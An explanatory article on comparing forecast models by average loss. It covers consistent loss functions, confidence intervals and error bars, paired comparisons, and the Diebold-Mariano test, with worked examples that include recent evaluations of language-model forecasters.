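# Comparing Forecast Models by Their Average Loss: Confidence Intervals, the Diebold-Mariano Test and the Model Confidence Set

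## What does a forecast's average loss measure?

Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics for judging predictions against what later happened. To compare several forecasters who predict the same quantity, an evaluator usually scores every forecast, averages each forecaster's scores over a test period and ranks the averages. The ranking shows who did best in that period, but the same forecaster might not come first in another. Statisticians have developed methods to assess this, including the Diebold-Mariano test for two forecasts and the model confidence set for many.

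Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, uses two forecasts of US inflation to illustrate the problem. One comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. In his hypothetical example, the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 over some sample and the bond market has one of 1.92. One of the two has to have the lower error in any given sample, even if they are equally accurate in the long run, so these figures don't show whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

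### Loss, expected loss and the loss differential

A loss is a number that scores one forecast against what happened, and lower is better. Triacca's lecture slides, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy of two Forecasts*, list three requirements for a loss function: it equals zero when the forecast is exactly right, it is never negative, and it grows with the size of the error. Squared error and absolute error both meet these requirements, and both give the same loss to a forecast that is too high as to one that is too low by the same amount. When one kind of error matters more than the other, an asymmetric loss fits better. One example is exp(λe) − 1 − λe, where e is the outcome minus the forecast and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a forecast 2 units too low has a loss of 4.39, and a forecast 2 units too high has a loss of 1.14.

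With n forecasts, the average loss is

L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n.

The evaluator uses a forecast's average loss to estimate its expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole process that generates the data. Diebold's 1.80 and 1.92 are sample averages, and a different stretch of years would have given different numbers.

The loss differential between two forecasters in period t is the first forecaster's loss minus the second's, dₜ = L₁ₜ − L₂ₜ. Its average equals the difference between their average losses, here 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12. The hypothesis of equal predictive ability is that the expected loss differential is zero.

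Many evaluators report the root mean squared error instead, because it has the same units as the quantity they forecast. Taking the root keeps the order of two forecasters (1.34 against 1.39 in the inflation example), but the result is no longer an average of per-period losses, and the gap between two roots is not an average of period-by-period differences. Tests therefore use the squared errors themselves. Averaging roots over several test periods can also change which model looks better. Suppose one model has mean squared errors of 1 and 9 in two equally long test periods, and another has 4.5 in both. The first has the lower average root, 2 against 2.12, but the second has the lower mean squared error over the two test periods together, 4.5 against 5.

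### Scoring on data the model has not seen

A flexible model can fit its training data closely and still forecast badly, so evaluators score models out-of-sample, on data not used to fit them. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to do this. With a fixed origin, the model makes all its forecasts from one date. On a single series, that gives only one forecast for each number of steps ahead, and the score may reflect something unusual about that period, such as the Christmas season. With a rolling origin, the evaluator moves the date forward and forecasts again.

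A fold is a split of the data into a part for fitting and a later part for scoring. With 60 months of sales, for example, the evaluator could fit the model on months 1 to 36 in the first fold and score it on months 37 to 48. In the second fold, an expanding window covers months 1 to 48, while a rolling window drops the oldest year and covers months 13 to 48, so its length stays at 36 months. With either window, the evaluator then scores the model on months 49 to 60. Expanding windows suit short series because they include all the earlier data. Rolling windows can help models that have no other way of giving older data less weight.

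The forecast horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead that a model forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a forecast one step ahead may depend mostly on the latest movements of a series, while one 400 steps ahead may depend mostly on its trend and seasonality. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and an average over all horizons hides this. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn of leakage. If an evaluator smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets, the model gets information about the test periods and its measured loss is too low.

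The choice of what to average matters as much as the split. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 forecasting methods on 67 months of data from 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. The method the marketplace already used ranked 2nd of 19 on the market total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, although both rankings used the same data, horizon and period.

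### How the choice of loss can reverse a ranking

Suppose forecaster P misses by 2 in each of four periods, while forecaster Q is exactly right twice, misses by 1 once and by 5 once.

| | Errors | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster P | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Forecaster Q | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Q is better by absolute error and P by squared error. Under squared error, one miss of 5 adds as much to the total loss as twenty-five misses of 1, so the forecaster who avoids large misses tends to have a lower average loss.

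More data would not necessarily remove such a disagreement. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several forecasters on them. A "statistician" knew how the data were generated and forecast each day's true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

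This happens because the mean of a distribution minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. The simulated values were strongly skewed, with many small ones and a few very large, so the median for each day was less than half the mean. A forecaster who reported that median had a mean absolute error of 0.86 and beat both. The statistician had forecast the mean, but absolute error is suited to judging forecasts of the median. Hewamalage and colleagues complain of a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers compare models by absolute error when theirs is the only one trained to minimise it.

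### Consistent losses

A loss is consistent for a quantity such as the mean if the correct forecast of that quantity minimises the expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for forecasts must either announce the loss in advance, or name the quantity to be forecast and score with a loss that is consistent for it.

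Naming the target still leaves infinitely many losses to choose from. Every loss of the form

L(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where y is the outcome, x the forecast and φ a convex function, is consistent for the mean. Statisticians call these Bregman losses. Setting φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Another member, known as QLIKE and common in forecasts of financial volatility, is y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. The two can disagree. Let the outcomes be 1 and 10. A forecaster who predicts 2 and 10 has a mean squared error of 0.5, and one who predicts 1 and 8 has 2.0. Under QLIKE the averages are 0.097 and 0.013, and the order is the opposite, because doubling a small number is a larger proportional mistake than taking a fifth off a large one.

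Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, showed that all Bregman losses rank two forecasters alike in expected loss if both use correctly specified models, neither model contains estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. In one of Patton's examples, the target depends on its own last five values, but one forecaster repeats the latest value and the other averages the latest two, so both models are misspecified (they have the wrong form). Repeating the latest value has the lower expected loss under squared error, while averaging has the lower one under more lopsided Bregman losses. In another example, both forecasters make perfect use of their information, but one has a weak signal that is often informative and the other has a warning of rare crises. Which forecaster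 is better depends on whether the loss puts more weight on errors at low values or at high ones.

Real forecasters seldom meet all three conditions, since nearly every model is an approximation with estimated coefficients. Patton therefore rejects the half of Gneiting's advice that treats naming the target as enough, and argues that forecasters should know the specific loss that will be used to evaluate them. The choice of loss does not always affect the ranking, however. For forecasts of shares that add up to one, *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) identifies a way of defining the average, based on Fisher-Rao geometry, under which every consistent loss gives the same ranking whatever the forecasts.

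Patton also compared real forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. A survey of professionals had a slightly lower average loss than a survey of consumers under squared error, but a higher one under some other Bregman losses. This is weaker evidence than the worked examples because there were only 136 quarterly observations and the difference was never statistically significant, so chance could have produced the change in ranking.

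The choice of loss is more likely to matter when selecting a model for one particular series than when comparing models overall. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for time-series models, compares rankings by absolute and by squared error over 232,200 evaluation instances. The overall rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.733 (1 would mean identical orders), but the same model was best under both losses in only 54.4% of individual instances.

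### Telling a difference from luck

The average loss is still uncertain after we choose a loss function. Here are the losses of two models over eight periods, with the loss differential below them.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Model B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7.25 |
| A − B | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |

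Model A's average loss is lower by 1.00, but its individual losses range from 2 to 12. Eight other periods would have given different averages and perhaps a different ranking. In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) simulated forecasts of rare, large financial losses where the better model was known. The difference in average loss over the sample frequently favored the worse model. Only a tiny fraction of days carried information about which model was better, so a handful of them could decide the result.

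The **standard error** of a sample average is its estimated standard deviation, which is roughly how far the average would typically move from one sample to another. For n independent losses, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual losses. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the standard error, since s stays about the same. This formula doesn't hold when losses in neighbouring periods are correlated, as they often are.

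Diebold's difference of −0.12 is 2.4 standard errors from zero if the standard error is 0.05, but only 0.6 standard errors from zero if it is 0.20. We cannot work out the standard error from the two mean squared errors alone.

A 95% **confidence interval** extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, when the sample is large enough for the normal distribution to apply. In the first case it goes from −0.22 to −0.02, and in the second from −0.51 to 0.27, which includes zero. The 95% means that, over many samples, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, if their assumptions hold.

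The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability, it is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. It is not the probability that the forecasts are equally good. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that another assumption is. Misreadings are common even among specialists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

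**Size** is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. A test that rejects when the p-value is below 0.05 should have a size of 5%, but its real size can be much higher if the standard error is too small. **Power** is how often a test rejects a false null hypothesis. If the true difference in the inflation example were −0.12, a test at the 5% level would detect it about 67% of the time with a standard error of 0.05, and about 9% of the time with a standard error of 0.20. With the larger standard error, a failure to reject gives almost no information about whether the survey is better.

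The **bootstrap** estimates the variability of an average by resampling the data instead of using a formula. For model A, it draws eight losses at random from the original eight, putting each back before drawing the next. One resample might be 9, 9, 2, 5, 12, 4, 8, 3, with a mean of 6.50, and another 4, 4, 3, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, with a mean of 4.50. After a thousand or so resamples, the standard deviation of their means estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of the means form a confidence interval. When losses in neighbouring periods resemble each other, the bootstrap draws runs of consecutive periods to keep some of that resemblance. Resampling only reuses the observed losses, so it cannot make up for a sample with too little variety. According to *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, the bootstrap's performance can deteriorate with fewer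 than 20 observations, and models A and B have only eight each.

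## What do the error bands around each model's average loss show?

Charts of average losses often have a bar or band around each model's average. It may show one standard deviation of the individual losses, one standard error of the average, or a 95% confidence interval, and many charts don't label which. Habibzadeh (2025) notes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation, while basic science papers mostly report the standard error. Readers may not notice a missing label. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students given a graph with unlabelled error bars pointed out that the type was unspecified.

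### Three bands for the same losses

Here are the three bands for models A and B, whose average losses over eight periods were 6.25 and 7.25.

| Band around the average | Model A | Model B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 2.88 to 9.62 | 3.80 to 10.70 | How much the loss varies from period to period |
| One standard error | 5.06 to 7.44 | 6.03 to 8.47 | How far the average would typically move in another sample |
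| 95% confidence interval | 3.43 to 9.07 | 4.36 to 10.14 | Which expected losses are compatible with the data |

The standard deviations are 3.37 and 3.45, and dividing them by √8 gives the standard errors, 1.19 and 1.22. Only the standard errors shrink with more data. With 800 periods as variable as these eight, model A's standard deviation would still be about 3.4, but its standard error would be only 0.12.

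The band of one standard error is a confidence interval with a low confidence level, which depends on the sample size. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the level as 68% in large samples and 58% with three observations, a difference that matters for bars computed from three or five folds. With eight observations, as here, the level is about 65%, and a 95% interval requires multiplying the standard error by 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96. The larger multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution and is needed because eight losses give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

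Model A's error band overlaps with model B's, whichever type of band the chart shows. The data may still separate the two models despite this overlap.

### Why the difference is more certain than the averages

Model A had the lower loss in six of the eight periods and tied in the other two. The mean loss differential is −1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.27. Its 95% confidence interval goes from −1.63 to −0.37 and excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.007. (This treats the eight differentials as independent. Dependence over time needs a different standard error, which the Diebold-Mariano test provides.)

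The individual losses vary much more than the differentials because they move together. In period 5 both models had their highest loss, 12 and 13, and in period 3 both had their lowest, 2 and 2. The correlation between the two series is 0.98. The variance of a difference takes this into account:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B).

The covariance, cov(A, B), is positive when both losses tend to be above their averages in the same periods. For these data the formula gives 11.36 + 11.93 − 2 × 11.36 = 0.57. Someone who looked only at the separate bands and assumed independence would leave out the last term and get 23.29, about 41 times as much. The standard error of the difference would then be 1.71 and the p-value about 0.57. Scoring the two models on separate, unrelated periods would take about 326 periods per model to bring the standard error down to 0.27.

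Suppose each model's loss in a given period is the sum of a difficulty that both models face and a part of its own. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the shared difficulty. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and it works only if both models forecast the same targets at the same times.

With squared errors the cancellation is usually partial. If the forecasts are f₁ and f₂ and the outcome is y, the loss differential is

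(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

If two models forecast 10 and 11, an outcome of 20 gives squared-error losses of 100 and 81, a differential of 19. An outcome of 30 gives losses of 400 and 361, a differential of 39. The second outcome roughly quadruples both losses but only doubles the differential, so pairing the losses by period still helps, although extreme outcomes also affect the comparison.

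How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two models' losses. If both models have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that value when the correlation is 0, equal to it when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.45 times it when the correlation is 0.9. The correlation of 0.98 in the example is very high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models by their scores on the same questions in standard tests. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Most of these scores were for right-or-wrong answers, so forecast losses may behave differently.

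*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that pairing might increase the variance when the two models' losses are negatively correlated. This could happen if one forecaster is habitually too high and the other too low, since any outcome that helps one hurts the other. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

### What we can and cannot read from overlap

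The standard error of the difference can't be larger than the sum of the separate standard errors, which it reaches only if the correlation is −1, or smaller than the gap between them, which it reaches only if the correlation is 1. For models A and B these limits are 2.41 and 0.03, so the separate bands alone barely constrain the standard error of the difference. Nicholls (2016) uses the limits to derive rules for reading charts in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*.

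If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference between the averages is significant at the 5% level, whatever the correlation. This is because the averages are further apart than the sum of the two half-widths, and the half-width of the interval for the difference is never larger than that sum. If the intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. For models scored on the same data, the only exception is when one interval lies entirely inside the other, in which case the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

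| Position of two 95% intervals | Models scored on independent samples | Models scored on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Significant | Significant |
| Overlap, but neither contains the other's average | Either | Either |
| At least one contains the other's average, but neither lies inside the other | Not significant | Either |
| One lies entirely inside the other | Not significant | Not significant |

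The column for independent samples assumes large samples. Greenland and colleagues give an example of its second row, in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap but the p-value for the difference is 0.03. They also note that the p-value is above 0.05 if one interval contains the other study's estimate. This is true for two independent studies but not for two models with correlated losses. The intervals for models A and B each contain the other model's average, yet the difference between the averages is clearly significant.

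All of these rules need valid intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that an interval can be much too narrow if it is calculated as though related observations were independent. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. Two intervals based on the smaller figure might not overlap even though the difference is not significant.

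For independent estimates, requiring that intervals not overlap is a stricter test than most readers realise. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of each average, so the difference is 2.77 of its own standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.006. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, suggests that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an overlap of about half the distance from the average to the end of its interval. Another option is to draw narrower intervals. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to matching a test at the 5% level. Neither method suits models scored on the same data, because the gap needed for significance then depends on the correlation between their losses, which the chart doesn't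 show.

A gap between one-standard-error bars is weak evidence of a difference. When two such bars just touch and the estimates are independent and equally precise, the p-value is about 0.16. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb that independent averages have to be about three standard errors apart to differ significantly, which leaves a gap of about one standard error between the bars. This rule also fails for paired losses, as it does for models A and B, whose averages are less than one standard error apart.

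Mistakes about overlapping error bars are common. Nicholls showed scientists three bar charts, each comparing two methods, and asked which pair was statistically equivalent. A large majority chose a pair whose error bars overlapped but whose difference was significant, though Nicholls admits the polls were uncontrolled. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists the belief that overlap means no difference as a false interpretation.

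### Separate intervals in recent forecast comparisons

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of events such as court rulings and policy decisions. They scored the answers to 1,499 questions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). They used the bootstrap to compute a separate 95% interval for each model.

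| Model | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

The intervals of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't overlap, so the difference between them is significant if the intervals are valid. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash and each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. For most of the other pairs, we can't tell from the table whether the difference is significant. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini look especially hard to separate, since each one's interval contains the other's average.

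Bosse and colleagues also counted how often one model beat another across 10,000 bootstrap resamples. GPT-5 had a lower Brier score than GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of them. If the two models' scores were independent, we would expect only about 84%, judging by the width of their intervals. The higher figure suggests a correlation of roughly 0.8, which is plausible because both models answered the same questions using the same background research. A share of 99.1% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is probably real even though the separate intervals don't show it.

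In a second experiment with 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro also received research and forecasts on several related subquestions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 (interval 0.122 to 0.161) to 0.132 (interval 0.115 to 0.149). The forecasts with subquestions were better in 94.4% of the resamples, so a 95% interval for the difference would include zero. The improvement is therefore not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, although the abstract calls it significant. The research on the subquestions also took place two days later and could have picked up newer information, which error bands would not show.

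In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of economic experiments from the plans researchers register in advance. The main table gives mean squared errors without intervals. On the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest error, 0.0213, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each had 0.0226. The averages alone can't show whether this gap is due to chance, and Vivalt notes that the differences between models are not always significant.

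Vivalt did make paired comparisons when checking whether the models' settings mattered. All the models except the oldest, GPT-5.1, forecast the same results again with a lower reasoning setting and a lower limit on output length. Vivalt then drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of papers, using the same sampled papers for both settings. Even within this one study, the size of a gap was a poor guide to its significance. For Opus 4.6, the new settings reduced the error by 2.4% over 36 papers, which was significant at the 5% level. Its 2.6% reduction over the 32 papers from February onwards was not significant, and neither was a 3.5% reduction for another model, Fable 5, over 21 papers.

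### Plotting the difference instead

The simplest solution is to choose a reference model, such as the one already in use, and plot each other model's average loss differential from it with a 95% confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero then means a significant difference at the 5% level. In the example, the chart would show a single point at −1.00 with a bar from −1.63 to −0.37. Miller recommends that evaluators also report the correlation between the two models' scores. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error from the separate ones, using the formula

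√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B).

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports intervals for the differences in Brier score between a base language model and five specially trained versions of it. One version improved on the base model by 0.0130, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0258 to −0.0013 and a 99% interval of −0.0290 to 0.0027, so the improvement is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Two other versions improved by 0.0207 and 0.0213. Testing whether one of those two is better than the other requires an interval for the difference between them, because checking whether their separate intervals overlap is not enough.

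*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a similar chart to show the average difference in skill between two weather forecasting systems, StormScope and WoFS, at each forecast horizon. The 95% intervals come from 929 pairs of forecasts that started at the same time. A second chart shows the individual differences instead of their average. With all horizons combined, StormScope scored higher in 863 of 918 cases, or 94%. A user can estimate from this percentage how often StormScope will give the better forecast, which an interval for the average difference doesn't show.

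Readers may not know whether a loss differential of 1.00 is large, because its units are awkward. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) suggest plotting the skill score, the percentage by which a model reduces the benchmark's average loss. For model A compared with model B, it is 1 − 6.25/7.25, or about 14%. They note that researchers usually don't report confidence intervals for skill scores. They also warn against reading a row of separate intervals as one result, since a chart with 20 forecast horizons has 20 intervals, any of which could miss the true value. They therefore construct wider bands that contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. One of their examples compares a model of the US economy whose coefficients change over time with a version whose coefficients are constant. The first model's skill score is 15% at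 the shortest horizon and positive at every horizon, but the wider band excludes zero only up to the third quarter.

Generally, no single error bar per model works for every comparison. In Wang's example, two models are similar and a third is very different from both. The difference between the similar models has a much smaller standard error than the difference between either of them and the third, so no single bar can fit both comparisons. For this reason, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, gives intervals only for pairs of models. When there are many models and no obvious reference, an evaluator can use the model confidence set. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) defines the best model by its expected loss differentials from all the others.

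Separate bands are still useful for questions about one model. If a company can tolerate an expected loss of up to 10, model A's interval of 3.43 to 9.07 suggests that the model is good enough. The standard deviation helps with planning because it shows how much the loss may vary from one period to the next, even when the average is known exactly. Separate standard errors are also enough to compare models scored on independent samples from the same source, because the covariance is then zero and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

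## How does the Diebold-Mariano test compare two forecasts?

The confidence interval for models A and B, −1.63 to −0.37, treats the eight loss differentials as independent. In practice, an event that spoils one month's forecast often spoils the next month's too. The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average loss differential by a standard error that accounts for this dependence over time, and compares the result with what chance alone would produce.

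Diebold and Mariano first proposed the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991), a discussion paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Diebold recalls that *Econometrica* rejected it after a long delay, with a quarter-page report expressing bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published the final version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), which now has more than 5,400 citations in the economics index EconPapers. Unlike earlier tests, theirs works with a wide variety of losses, including asymmetric ones. The forecast errors can be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasters.

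### From loss differentials to a test statistic

For n forecasts made h periods ahead, the original recipe has five steps.

1. Calculate the loss differential for each period, d₁, d₂, …, dₙ.
2. Average them to get d̄.
3. Estimate the long-run variance, ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁). Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the differentials and γ̂ⱼ is their autocovariance at lag j, which is the sum of (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄) over all pairs of periods j apart, divided by n.
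4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n).
5. Compare the result with the standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal predictive ability at the 5% level.

A negative statistic means the first forecaster had the lower average loss. Step 3 includes the autocovariances because the variance of a sum includes the variance of each term once and the covariance of each pair of terms twice. If neighbouring differentials tend to be high or low together, their average varies more from sample to sample than an average of independent numbers would.

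For one-step forecasts (h = 1) there are no autocovariances to add. The eight differentials for models A and B are −1, −1, 0, −2, −1, −2, 0 and −1, with an average of −1. Their deviations from the average are 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 1 and 0, and the squares add up to 4. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.5, so the standard error is √(0.5/8) = 0.25 and the statistic is −1/0.25 = −4.0. Under the normal distribution the p-value is about 0.00006.

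That p-value is too small, because the normal distribution is accurate only in large samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two corrections. One is to multiply the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n],

and the other is to compare the result with Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example the factor is √(7/8) = 0.935, which brings the statistic to −3.74. With 7 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.007, more than 100 times the first one, although both reject equal predictive ability.

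The factor is needed because deviations from the sample average tend to be slightly smaller than deviations from the true mean. At h = 1, it has the same effect as dividing the sum of squares by 7 instead of 8, so the corrected test is identical to an ordinary paired t-test. The factor matters more at longer horizons. With 40 forecasts, it is 0.99 for one step ahead, 0.91 for four and 0.71 for twelve.

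### Why forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors

Suppose an analyst forecasts three months ahead at the end of every month. The January forecast is for April, so its error reflects the surprises of February, March and April. The February forecast is for May, so its error reflects the surprises of March, April and May. The two errors therefore share the surprises of March and April. The January and March errors share only those of April, and the January and April errors share none.

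Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, derive this in general. They write the target as its mean plus a weighted sum of present and past shocks, yₜ = μ + εₜ + b₁εₜ₋₁ + b₂εₜ₋₂ + …, where the shocks are uncorrelated with each other. The best linear forecast h steps ahead uses all the shocks up to time t, so its error consists of the later ones:

εₜ₊ₕ + b₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + bₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁.

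Two such errors share shocks only if the forecasts are fewer than h periods apart, which is why the original method stops at lag h − 1.

For example, with h = 3, b₁ = 0.8, b₂ = 0.5 and shocks with variance 1, the error has a variance of 1.89 and autocovariances of 1.2 at lag 1, 0.5 at lag 2 and zero after that. If two forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors of this kind, the differential in squared error has autocorrelations of 0.40 and 0.07 at lags 1 and 2. Its long-run variance is then 1 + 2 × 0.47 = 1.95 times its ordinary variance, so the correct standard error is 1.4 times the one that assumes independence. An average differential that is 2.5 standard errors from zero under the assumption of independence, with a p-value of 0.012, is only 1.8 standard errors from zero after the correction, with a p-value of 0.07.

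Small autocorrelations can also add up. For a forecast twelve steps ahead, eleven autocorrelations of only 0.1 each would more than triple the long-run variance.

The dependence in real loss differentials may extend past lag h − 1. The derivation assumes the best possible forecasts, and Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, list suboptimal forecasts, misspecified models and estimated coefficients as reasons for longer dependence. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, add that if calm and turbulent periods cluster, the losses stay correlated for longer than the errors. But Diebold and Lopez point out that the overlap affects both forecasters, so some of the correlation may cancel in the differential. An evaluator can check how long the dependence lasts by calculating the autocorrelations of the differential.

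The calculation can also fail when there are few observations. If models A and B had forecast two steps ahead, the autocovariance at lag 1 would be −0.25 and the estimated long-run variance would be 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. The standard error would then be zero, leaving the test statistic undefined.

### The same test as a regression

Diebold notes that anyone with regression software can run the test by regressing the loss differential on a constant,

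dₜ = μ + uₜ.

The least-squares estimate of μ is the average differential. The software's usual standard error assumes that the differentials are independent, so the evaluator instead uses a HAC standard error, which is robust to changing variance and autocorrelation. The t-statistic for the constant is then the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Programs differ in how many lags they include, how they weight them and whether they apply a small-sample correction, so they can give different p-values for the same data.

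The regression form can also show when one model is better. Suppose periods 4 to 6 in the example were a recession. Adding a variable that equals 1 in those periods and 0 otherwise gives a constant of −0.60, which is model A's average advantage in normal times, and a coefficient of −1.07 on the recession variable. Model A's average advantage in the recession is their sum, −1.67. A regression on a constant alone would give only the overall average of −1.00.

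The same standard error gives a confidence interval for the expected loss differential:

d̄ ± c × SE,

where c is the critical value. With the normal distribution the interval for models A and B is −1 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −1.49 to −0.51. With the corrections of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, the standard error is 0.25/0.935 = 0.267 and the critical value is 2.36, so the interval is −1.63 to −0.37 again. For longer horizons it would differ from the one that assumes independence.

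Diebold and Lopez argue that users of forecasts usually want to know how large a difference is as well as whether it is zero. They criticise an older test that only ranked the forecasters in each period, because it ignored the size of the differences. For short records, though, Diebold and Mariano also proposed tests that use only part of this information, or none of it, but give exact p-values. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how often each forecaster had the lower loss. Model A won all six periods that were not ties. If each model were equally likely to win each period, and the periods were independent, the probability that one of them would win all six would be 2/64, or 0.03.

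The null hypothesis of the sign test, however, is that the median differential, rather than the mean, is zero. Suppose one forecaster's loss is lower than the other's by 1 in nine periods out of ten and higher by 20 in the tenth, so that its average loss is higher by 1.1. In a long record, the sign test would favour this forecaster, and the Diebold-Mariano test would favour the other one.

### What the test assumes about the loss differential

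The test does not need to know where the forecasts came from. Diebold stresses that they may come from a survey, a financial market, expert judgement or a company's secret model. (When the forecasts come from models with estimated coefficients, whether the result also applies to the models is a separate question.) The assumption is about the loss differential alone. It must have

- the same mean μ in every period,
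- the same finite, positive variance in every period, and
- autocovariances that depend only on how far apart two periods are, and not on the date.

Statisticians call such a series covariance stationary. Diebold and Lopez also specify that it should have short memory, meaning that its autocovariances fade quickly as the periods get further apart. Otherwise the average may not converge as the sample grows, and the normal distribution may not apply.

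The losses themselves need not be stationary, because subtracting one from the other also removes a shared difficulty that drifts. In Diebold's example, the shared component xₜ has no fixed average, while each forecaster's own component is stable:

L₁ₜ = xₜ + ε₁ₜ and L₂ₜ = xₜ + ε₂ₜ.

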